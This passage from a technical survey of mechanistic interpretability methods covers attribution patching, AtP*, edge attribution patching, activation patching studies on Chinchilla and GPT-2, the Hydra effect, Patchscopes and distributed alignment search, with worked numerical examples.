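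Nanda dates the post to 4 February 2023 and the work at Anthropic to early 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the index of posts on his website. The post's contents support the 2023 date, because it discusses causal scrubbing, which Redwood published in December 2022. Some later papers cite the post as 2022, which is the year of the original project.

By March 2024, Nanda was at Google DeepMind, where he advised the laboratory's study of attribution patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Google DeepMind alongside Arthur Conmy, who had given feedback on the post.

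Since at least 2016, researchers had used formulas similar to attribution patching's to decide which parts of a neural network they could delete to make it smaller, and a 2021 study had used one to find causally important components. Nanda wrote that he had not come across a gradient method aimed specifically at the small, controlled differences between a clean and a corrupted prompt. He connected the earlier formulas to activation patching and explained when the approximation was likely to hold.

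### Scoring connections between components

Nanda also extended the estimate from components to the connections between them. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can consider changing what one component (the sender) contributes to another's input (the receiver) while everything else reads the original stream. The estimate is:

estimated effect of a connection = (clean output of sender − corrupted output of sender) · gradient of the metric for the receiver's input

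The gradient in this formula covers only the influence that passes through the receiver. The saved activations and gradients are enough to score every connection, with some extra multiplication for each pair. This matters because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Changing one connection is also a small change, so the straight-line approximation is more likely to hold.

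On the indirect-object task, most pairs of heads had scores near zero, and some of the known connections were among the highest-scoring. For example, one of the S-inhibition heads received information from two induction heads and a duplicate token head, and passed it to the name movers' queries. The scores also suggested that a name mover influences the queries of the negative name movers in later layers, which might be part of how the model compensates for damage. Nanda presented these findings as preliminary and hoped the method would help Conmy's team with ACDC, the automated circuit search they were then developing.

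Syed, Rager and Conmy took up the suggestion later in 2023. In their NeurIPS workshop paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, they estimated the importance of every connection and removed the least important ones. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. Researchers now usually call this method edge attribution patching.

ACDC needs a forward pass for each connection, while edge attribution patching scores all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Syed and his co-authors reported that it still outperformed all existing methods at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

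Edge attribution patching got better results than ACDC, even though ACDC's slower search has the advantage of keeping deleted connections corrupted, so its later decisions take earlier deletions into account. Edge attribution patching scores every connection in the intact model and cannot detect when two of them are substitutes for each other. Its better results suggest that these interactions mattered less on the test tasks than ACDC's weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to thresholds and to the order of the search. The better results could also reflect errors in the reference circuits.

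Attribution patching restricts the choice of metric more than ACDC, which did best with the KL divergence. The KL divergence is at its minimum of 0 in the unmodified clean run, so its gradient there is zero, and an estimate that starts from that run would give every connection a score of 0. Researchers who start there need a different metric, such as the logit difference.

### Google DeepMind's two corrections

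Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, set out to find which important components attribution patching misses. All four authors worked at Google DeepMind. They copied corrupted activations into the clean run, the direction used in path patching and causal scrubbing, and so took the gradient on the clean run:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric on the clean run

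They averaged the absolute values of the estimates across several pairs of prompts, as Syed and his co-authors had done. A component with estimated effects of +2 on one pair and −2 on another scores 2 instead of 0.

Attribution patching missed some components because attention was saturated. Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of components with the true one and found many keys and queries far down the list that should have been near the top. For many of these, a real patch changed the attention weights a lot, as in the move from 8 to 0.

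Their correction calculates the change in attention exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. To correct the estimate for a query, the researcher combines the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run and computes the attention weights that would result. The estimate is then:

corrected effect = (new attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient of the metric for the attention weights

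Suppose the metric has a gradient of 4 with respect to the weight in the sigmoid example. For the move from 8 to 0, the uncorrected estimate is 4 × −0.003, or about −0.01, and the corrected estimate is 4 × −0.5 = −2. For keys, the researcher also adds up the effects over all later positions, because each of them can attend to the same key. An efficient version of the calculation takes less compute than two forward passes for all the queries and keys in the model.

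The other missed components had direct and indirect effects that nearly cancelled. A neuron can raise the right answer's score directly while also causing a later layer to lower it. In a hypothetical case, the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

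To interrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They called this GradDrop. For a model with L layers, the combined score on one pair of prompts is:

GradDrop score = (sum of the sizes of the L estimates) / (L − 1)

If the neuron from the example is in the first of four layers and its indirect effect passes entirely through the third, blocking the first layer removes the neuron's influence and gives an estimate of 0. Blocking the second or fourth leaves the estimate at 0.01. Blocking the third leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. The score is (0 + 0.01 + 1.00 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.34. The sum is divided by L − 1 because one of the L estimates, with the neuron's own layer blocked, is always 0. The score is higher than the true effect of 0.10, but its purpose is to get the neuron onto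 the shortlist, where a real patch will measure the effect.

GradDrop requires much more computation than the attention correction. In a 48-layer model such as GPT-2 XL, it takes 48 backward passes, or about half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results. The team called attribution patching with both corrections AtP*.

### Tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They examined individual neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, counting each token position separately.

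One pair of prompts required the model to name a city's country, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. Another used the indirect-object task, and a third paired two unrelated pieces of text. The team also used two larger sets, one with 120 pairs of indirect-object sentences and one that tested whether the model would continue with "a" or "an". The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

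They measured the total number of forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. A method that produced a perfect ranking would need ten real patches to verify the top ten components. Any extra passes would come from computing the ranking or checking components that turned out to be less important.

They compared attribution patching with patching components one by one and with three ways of patching many at once:

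- Subsampling patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that include a component with that of the sets that don't.
- The blocks method patches fixed groups and examines the members of the most important groups first.
- The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside larger groups.

All three rely on the effects of separate patches roughly adding up. They did better than the one-by-one search, but attribution patching did significantly better than any of them, and the corrections improved it further. Its advantage shrank only somewhat on the unrelated texts, so the method does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

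The attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on the city prompts. GradDrop helped more with neurons, moving three badly underestimated ones up the ranking. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The median ratio was 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled there, although two indirect effects might have.

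GradDrop was less useful on the larger sets of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact wording, so a neuron missed on one pair will often be detected on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommended both corrections for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommended only the attention correction for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons. For whole layers, they advised that ordinary activation patching might be safer.

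Even with both corrections, the method missed a small minority of important components. To estimate how serious the remaining errors might be, the team set aside the highest-scoring components, patched random subsets of the rest, and calculated an upper limit on the effect of any single remaining component. In one example, they set aside the top 1,024 and computed limits at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Patching more subsets tightens the limit, but the calculation assumes that effects are roughly additive, which is false for a pair of components that matter only together.

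Kramár and colleagues checked the estimates against real patches, so their results, unlike the comparison with ACDC, don't depend on whether earlier researchers had identified the right circuit by hand. But real patches can also understate a component's importance when later components compensate for its loss, as another Google DeepMind team had found in *The Hydra Effect*. The study also tested only how well the method ranks components, so it doesn't support reading the estimates as effect sizes without running the real patches.

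### Integrated gradients and faithfulness

A university group addressed the same problem for connections between components. Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle of the University of Amsterdam worked with Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a co-author of both the 2020 gender-bias study and the causal tracing paper. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), they kept edge attribution patching's way of scoring and pruning connections but replaced its single gradient with an average of several.

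The average comes from integrated gradients, an established method for explaining a model's output by its inputs. The researcher measures the slope at several points on the way from one input to the other, rather than only at the starting point. Nanda had called integrated gradients his favourite gradient-based method in his post and noted that it could also apply to internal activations.

The sigmoid shows why this helps. At five evenly spaced points between 8 and 0 (7.2, 5.6, 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8), the slopes are 0.0007, 0.0037, 0.0177, 0.0763 and 0.2139. Multiplying their average, 0.0624, by the input change of −8 gives an estimated output change of −0.4996. The true change is −0.4997, and the estimate from the slope at 8 alone was −0.003.

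In a language model, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov blended the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, ran a forward and a backward pass on each blend, and averaged the gradients. With five blends, the estimate takes roughly four times as much computation as the original, but still far less than patching each connection. Google DeepMind's attention correction takes less computation but addresses only one kind of nonlinearity, while averaging gradients can help with any kind. Averaging is still not exact for individual connections, because blending the inputs changes every activation at once and a patch changes only one connection.

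They also objected to judging a circuit by how much it overlaps with a known one. In an invented example, a model computes an answer through a chain of three heads, A to B to C. A proposed circuit that includes all three heads but omits the connection from B to C would match the known circuit's heads perfectly, yet it couldn't perform the task, which a faithfulness test would reveal.

Their experiments on GPT-2 Small found this kind of discrepancy. Circuits from both the original and the averaged version overlapped heavily with circuits that earlier researchers had found by direct intervention, but the averaged version's circuits were more faithful. This weakens the evidence from the 2023 comparison with ACDC, which judged circuits by their agreement with manually found ones. Faithfulness scores vary with the choice of replacement, but they at least measure whether the circuit works.

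### Why the low cost suited laboratories

University researchers working on GPT-2 Small did not need attribution patching for many experiments, because the model is small enough to patch every attention head in turn. The method helped them most when they wanted to test tens of thousands of connections or repeat a search over many prompts.

Exhaustive activation patching is impractical on models as large as those AI laboratories build. Kramár and colleagues calculated that Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. For each pair of prompts, activation patching would need a forward pass for every combination, while attribution patching would need only two forward passes and one backward pass. Google DeepMind's summary of the study therefore recommends attribution patching as a filter to run before activation patching.

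The method also requires only two prompts and a metric, not a full explanation as in causal scrubbing. Laboratories already run backward passes on their largest models during training, so they have most of the necessary software. One variant in Nanda's post needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. This variant is quicker to set up but lacks the control that a matched pair of prompts provides.

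In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of March 2024, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones also wrote that finding circuits could be labour-intensive, and proposed using learned features to make it easier. Anthropic and OpenAI both later applied gradient-based attribution to such features.

Up to 2024, there is less public evidence of attribution patching of heads and neurons than the method's origins suggest. Google DeepMind's study earns the grade "tried once". The study is thorough, but all its experiments used Pythia, and Chinchilla appears only in the compute estimate. Anthropic falls just short of the same grade because Nanda published the work after leaving the company and in a personal capacity. His post is still good first-hand evidence that Anthropic's interpretability team was exploring the method about a year before it was made public.

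## Activation patching on the laboratories' own large models, 2023–2024

In July 2023, Google DeepMind researchers ran ordinary activation patching on Chinchilla. Nobody else could have done the experiment, because outsiders could not download Chinchilla's weights. A second Google DeepMind paper that month used a smaller private model from the same family. Eight months later, Google DeepMind tested AtP* on Pythia. Other laboratory work of the period, including papers by Google and Tel Aviv University researchers and a tool from OpenAI, used models that anyone could download.

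### How Chinchilla chooses a letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, with 64 attention heads in each layer. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on subjects from biology to accounting. Each prompt listed four answers labelled A to D and ended just before the correct letter.

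The study needed a large model because a smaller one could not do the task. Chinchilla gave the right letter for 68% of multiple-choice questions, while a 7-billion-parameter version managed 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller version reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, so it could identify some answers but not match them to their letters. Lieberum and his co-authors studied only how Chinchilla matched an answer to its letter, on six topics that it handled well.

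They began with direct logit attribution, measuring how much more each component added to the correct letter's score than to the average score of the four letters, so a head that raised all four equally would score 0. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. The researchers then patched the components this step had identified, though Yao and Prakash's course page describes only the attribution.

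For each patch, the researchers took two questions with different answers, such as A and C. They copied a component's output from the C run into the A run and measured how much the score of C rose relative to the other letters. This method, called denoising, measures a component's total effect, including everything that later layers do in response. The total effects were only loosely related to the direct contributions. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain. One head in layer 24 had a small direct contribution but a very large total effect.

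Patching all 45 components together restored most of the model's accuracy. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the researchers had chosen the components that write most of the answer directly to the output. Copying all of them is close to copying the answer.

The attention patterns say more about the mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads into four rough groups:

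- Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise the score of that letter.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- Uniform heads spread their attention over all four letters.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that has already reached the last few tokens.

Each label comes before the text of its answer, and a transformer of this kind passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the position of "B" holds no information about what answer B says. The correct letter heads therefore probably look up the letter for an answer that the model has already chosen. To find the source of that choice, the researchers used path patching, with the heads' queries as the receivers. The strongest senders included three heads that attend to the end of the correct answer's text and carry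 information from it to the last token. The researchers called these three heads content gatherers, and the most important was the layer 24 head with the puzzling total effect.

This experiment raises Google DeepMind's grade for path patching to "tried once". The researchers also described their test of all 45 components as essentially a simplified version of causal scrubbing. The test lacked the full method's recursive resampling, so it does not change the laboratory's grade for causal scrubbing.

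### Where the explanation stopped working

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads use to find the right label. They found that three dimensions of the heads' query and key vectors were enough to distinguish the four letters. When they replaced the full queries and keys with three-dimensional versions, the heads worked as well as before on ordinary MMLU questions.

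They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should also work with other labels, which the researchers tested by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered between a third and a half of the loss |
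| Numbers as labels | The heads appeared to contribute nothing |

The result for numbers is hard to interpret because Chinchilla did badly with them even without patching. The result for random letters is clearer. The heads' queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but less strongly, so the three dimensions seem to encode both general list position and something specific to A, B, C and D, a distinction that ordinary exam questions alone would not have revealed.

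Another anomaly was that, on questions whose answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, meaning that patching them in made the right letter less likely. The researchers did not know why. Because of this and the large variation between prompts, they decided not to use total effects to shorten their list. They concluded that existing techniques could be applied to a 70-billion-parameter model but gave noisy and sometimes contradictory results.

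### The Hydra effect

Such contradictions may arise partly because later layers react to a patch. *The Hydra Effect* measured this reaction in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". McGrath and his co-authors replaced a whole layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt. They repeated this with 15 different prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

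They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds by itself to the score of the model's preferred answer, and the total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

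Two reactions explain the difference. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs also normally push down the score of the leading answer, and they pushed less when an attention layer that supported that answer was missing. In an invented example, an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score. After its removal, a later attention layer adds 0.8 more than before and the MLPs subtract 0.6 less:

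total effect = −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.6

Later layers have restored 70% of the loss, about the average McGrath and colleagues found for the middle layers. A researcher who measured only the total effect would see less than a third of what the layer contributes in the intact model.

A total effect of zero is harder still to interpret, because either self-repair or erasure can produce it. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x comes from an early layer and f from a later one. In self-repair, f is normally 0 but replaces x if x is removed. If x is 5, the output is 5 + 0 = 5 before the ablation and 0 + 5 = 5 after it. In erasure, f always cancels x, so the output is 5 − 5 = 0 before and 0 − 0 = 0 after. The ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though the early layer produced the whole answer under self-repair and none of it under erasure. A researcher has to compare the later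 layer's output before and after the ablation to tell them apart.

The team discovered this while trying to automate ablation with a method similar to ACDC. Compensation distorts any search that ranks components by total effect, and each further deletion changes how the other components behave. Compensation was usually incomplete, however, so such a search can still detect some effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about backup heads, noting that the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

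Wang's team had suspected that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, although it could still add to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training occasionally breaks components and so rewards models that can do without them. Their evidence covers whole layers and factual prompts in a single model. Interest in self-repair has continued outside Google DeepMind's papers on Chinchilla. Both *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cite McGrath and colleagues' study.

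### Attention knockout and Patchscopes

Researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University developed two related methods on open models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used one of these, attention knockout, to study when information about a subject reaches the end of a prompt. Attention knockout shows when information moves between two positions, whereas causal tracing shows where restoring an activation brings back an answer.

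In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to combine "Beats Music" with "owned by" to predict "Apple". Only attention can carry information between positions, so the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the subject. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the model converted them into weights. If a head's weights on three positions were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first would change them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

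The team blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation ("owned by") before the subject.

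Before that transfer, early MLPs add information about the subject to the position of its last token. By the later layers, nearly half of the 50 words that this position most strongly suggested were related to the subject, such as "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". Like Meng, Geva and colleagues give MLPs at the subject's last token a central role, but they also observed attention heads helping to select the right fact in about 70% of predictions.

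Attention knockout is a form of ablation because it uses no values from a second prompt. Like other forms of ablation, it may create patterns that never occurred in training, because a head that can't attend to its main target must attend more to other tokens.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) changed the purpose of patching. It moved an activation into an unrelated prompt that made the model describe the activation in words, rather than measuring how the activation affected the original answer.

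1. Run the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the residual stream at the last token of the name, at one layer.
2. Run it on a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model write a description.

A vector from either of the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, an open model, produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. A vector from layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and one from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself. The model evidently combined the words of "Diana, Princess of Wales" step by step, starting from the last word.

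Patchscopes can also extract single facts. To test whether a vector for "United States" contains the country's largest city, the researchers inserted it at the "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". On 12 such tasks in GPT-J, the method did significantly better than a trained probe on six and worse on one. Its accuracy in identifying a company's chief executive was 48%, compared with 5% for the probe. The comparison somewhat favours Patchscopes, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared with any choice of target layer, and the probe had fewer than 40 training examples on half the tasks.

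Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledged that the layers after the patch can add information, so the vector may identify only the country and those layers may supply New York. A good description also doesn't show that the model would have used that information in the original prompt, a limitation Patchscopes shares with probes even though it works by patching.

The collaboration was linked to earlier Google work through Asma Ghandeharioun, who was also an author of Hase's study of causal tracing. If Google Research and Google DeepMind count as one laboratory, their publications from January 2023 to March 2024 qualify for the grade "used routinely in research" for activation patching. The case for Google DeepMind alone is weaker, because the two Chinchilla papers and AtP* appeared within eight months and János Kramár was an author of all three. None of this work reaches the highest grade,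 because it did not examine a model that Google offered to the public.

### OpenAI's Transformer Debugger

On 12 March 2024, OpenAI announced *Transformer Debugger*, a software tool for investigating why a small language model behaves as it does on a particular prompt. A user could ask why the model chose one token over another, or why an attention head attended to a certain word. The tool identified components that contributed to the behaviour and displayed automatically written explanations of what activates them.

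Users could then intervene in the forward pass without writing code and see how the behaviour changed. They could examine neurons, attention heads and latents, which are the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features, many of which have a readable meaning. Laboratory research soon moved towards studying latents as well.

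The release contained a library for running GPT-2 models and their autoencoders, as InfoQ (2024) reported. It is evidence of what OpenAI's researchers found useful on small models, but it does not show that they intervened on GPT-4 or any other model behind ChatGPT. Intervening in a forward pass can also mean plain ablation rather than patching between prompts. A public tool suggests more than a single experiment, but without published results, OpenAI's grade for activation patching can be no higher than "tried once".

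William S, who managed the team, wrote that four people had worked on understanding features in context, work that led to the tool. He resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, about a month before the release.

### Noise or another prompt, probability or logits

By the time laboratories were publishing this work, researchers could get different answers to the same question depending on how they set up the patch. The four Google studies differed in almost every aspect of that setup.

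| Study | What the researchers changed | Source of the new value | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Heads and MLPs | A question with a different answer | Score of the right letter relative to the other letters |
| *The Hydra Effect* | Whole layers | Other factual prompts | Score of the likeliest token relative to the vocabulary average |
| Geva and colleagues | Attention between positions | None (attention blocked) | Probability of the answer |
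| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Residual stream | An unrelated prompt | Text that the model writes |

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated known experiments with different methods of corrupting the prompt and different measures of the result, to examine the effect of these choices. Fred Zhang, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, did this work during an internship at Google. The paper lists Nanda as an independent researcher, although the Chinchilla study had listed him at Google DeepMind two months earlier.

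They first compared the random noise used in causal tracing with token replacement, which swaps "The Eiffel Tower" for a similar subject such as "The Colosseum". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng's team had reported, but the peak almost disappeared with token replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

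Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the fact being tested. They checked this on the indirect-object circuit. On normal sentences, the name mover heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. After token replacement, these heads worked as usual and attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that results from noise were illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

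Patching several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. With groups of three, five and ten MLP layers, the highest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The middle-layer peak in causal tracing therefore reflects the combined effect of several layers, and may look much weaker when each layer is patched alone.

The comparison of measures produced a case where the choice decided whether a component appeared in the results at all. Head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right name. After token replacement, the model gave the original name a probability of only 0.03. Patching in a head that lowers it further could reduce this to 0 at most, a change of −0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average:

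lower threshold = 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

The head's effect on probability was only −0.022, so measuring probability missed it. Logit difference detected it because a logit can fall without limit, while a probability can't fall below zero. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability was only 0.0005, so measuring probability missed both negative name movers.

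The choice of measure also affected the result for facts. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect, as Meng's account requires, only when they measured probability.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens where suitable prompts exist and using logit difference as the usual measure. They also advised varying which words to corrupt. They missed most of the name movers when they changed the second mention of the giver's name, but found all three with almost every method when they changed the first two names.

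### The practical guide

Heimersheim and Nanda turned findings like these into a procedure. They suggest starting with large units, such as the residual stream at each layer, then moving to single heads or neurons, and using path patching last to find which components affect each other. They also suggest exploring with prompts that differ in one narrow respect, then confirming a finished circuit with prompts that vary everything the explanation is meant to cover.

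They argue against using probability because the same change in a word's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit. If the word's probability was 0.2%, it rises to about 1.5%. If it was 20%, it rises to about 65%. The component's contribution is the same, but the second increase is more than thirty times as large. Logit difference avoids this problem, though it can also improve when the model is damaged in a general way. They therefore recommend calculating several measures, which takes little computation compared with running the model, and looking more closely when the measures disagree.

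The guide refers readers who want to learn the technique to the exercises in ARENA, an online course with a chapter on transformer interpretability. This helped give newcomers a common starting point. The more experienced researchers were already closely connected, as the acknowledgements in their papers show. Heimersheim commented on drafts of the Chinchilla study, as did Goldowsky-Dill, who led Redwood's path patching paper, and Variengien, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit. Zhang thanked Ghandeharioun and Kramár for discussions and later commented on the guide.

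The advice narrowed the range of methods but did not produce a single standard. The guide reports that researchers had largely stopped using noise. AtP*, published a few months after Zhang's paper, used the log probability of the correct token as its measure. Heimersheim and Nanda also consider this a good measure, but it cannot distinguish a component that favours one name from one that favours names in general.

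### Access to weights and computing power

Researchers cannot patch a model through a chat window or an ordinary text interface. Even inside Google DeepMind, patching large models took some work. Lieberum and coauthors thanked two colleagues for help connecting to the company's language models and for accepting the changes that interpretability research required. Kramár had to redesign the team's code extensively because the first version handled only small models.

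Even with the laboratory's computing power, the researchers had to choose in advance a small part of Chinchilla to examine. For one analysis, they measured the total effects of the 45 selected components on 1,024 prompts, which took about 46,000 patched runs. Doing the same for all 5,200 attention heads and MLPs would have taken 5.3 million. Each run of Chinchilla also needs roughly 600 times as much computation per token as a run of GPT-2 Small.

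Private access helped some studies more than others. The multiple-choice study depended on an ability that the smaller Chinchilla models lacked. *The Hydra Effect* used a model only slightly larger than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which university researchers could already download and patch. Zhang and Nanda's experiments used no model larger than GPT-J.

Researchers outside the laboratories have since gained more open-weight models to study. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of attention and MLP layers in Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs to recalling a fact at the subject's last token, so the account based on GPT-2 does not hold for every transformer. A laboratory that studied only its own models would have missed this difference.

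*PatchBench* (2026) covers an even wider range of models, with open models from four developers and Llama-4-Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. However, it uses the name "activation patching" for methods that steer a model's behaviour, so it is evidence that researchers could access activations, not that they used the procedure described here. Its main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it used Llama-4-Scout only for a supplementary check.

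Researchers can also intervene on much smaller parts than laboratories did in 2023. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, Heimersheim and Arnau Marin-Llobet describe setting single weights to zero in a published transformer that has few nonzero weights. They measure how each change affects the model's predictions over many text samples. Outsiders still cannot patch a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private, so they cannot check whether a mechanism found in an open model also operates there.

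## Distributed alignment search and causal abstraction, 2023–2026

Most of the patches described so far replace everything a component has computed, such as the full output of an attention head or the whole residual stream at one token. These vectors usually carry several pieces of information, and the patch moves all of them at once. In 2023, the Stanford researchers who had introduced interchange interventions published distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the directions in a vector that carry a chosen variable, so that a patch can move that variable and leave the rest in place.

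### Variables that no single neuron holds

The values of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one neuron per axis. A network need not store a variable along either axis. If it stores the variable along a diagonal, each neuron holds a mixture of that variable and others, and swapping one neuron between two runs swaps part of each variable.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and outputs "true" only if both are true. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to produce two hidden values. The network then adds these values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

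A researcher might think that the first hidden unit stores the first input. In the table, the first input is false in the base run and true in the source run. If this is right, copying the unit's value from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "true".

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
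| Source: true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with first unit from source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with first rotated coordinate from source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping the first unit gives the wrong answer, even though the network handles all four input combinations correctly. But if the researcher first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates equal the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the right answer, as the last row shows, so the network does store the first input separately, but along a tilted direction.

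### The intervention and its training

When a variable lies along a single direction, the swap changes the base activation only along that direction. If v is a vector of length 1 pointing that way, the formula is:

new activation = base + (v · source − v · base) v

For example, a layer of two neurons might have the values (1, 0) in the base run and (0, 3) in the source run. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 corresponds to the sum of the neurons. Then v · source is 3/√2 and v · base is 1/√2. The difference is 2/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). Adding this to the base activation gives the new activation, (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). Its sum is 3, as in the source run, and the first number minus the second is 1, as in the base run. Replacing only the first neuron's value with its source value would have given (0, 0), whose sum and difference match neither run.

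A variable may need several directions. The general version rotates both activations with a matrix R, takes some of the rotated coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back:

new activation = R⁻¹(K R base + S R source)

Here S keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and K does the reverse. DAS finds R by training:

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, picks one of its variables, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions to search.
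2. For a pair of inputs, the researcher swaps the variable in the algorithm and records the answer.
3. The researcher makes the matching swap in the network, using the current R.
4. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's answer.

In symbols, the training looks for the R that minimises

sum over base–source pairs of CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's answer after the swap)

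CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the algorithm's answer. The network's weights never change. Afterwards, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer for A, A, B, B is "true" because both pairs match, and the answer for A, B, C, C is "false" because only one pair does. A network could check each pair and compare the results. It could also store only the result for the left pair, or only the first object, and compute the rest in one later step. All three algorithms give correct answers, so the network's behaviour alone does not show which one it uses.

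In the first layer, DAS reached 100% for the algorithm that checks both pairs, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. For the algorithm that stores the first object, DAS stayed near 50%, which is about chance. The researchers then trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside the directions that carried "the left pair matches". It also scored about 50%, so the network had stored the relation without the objects.

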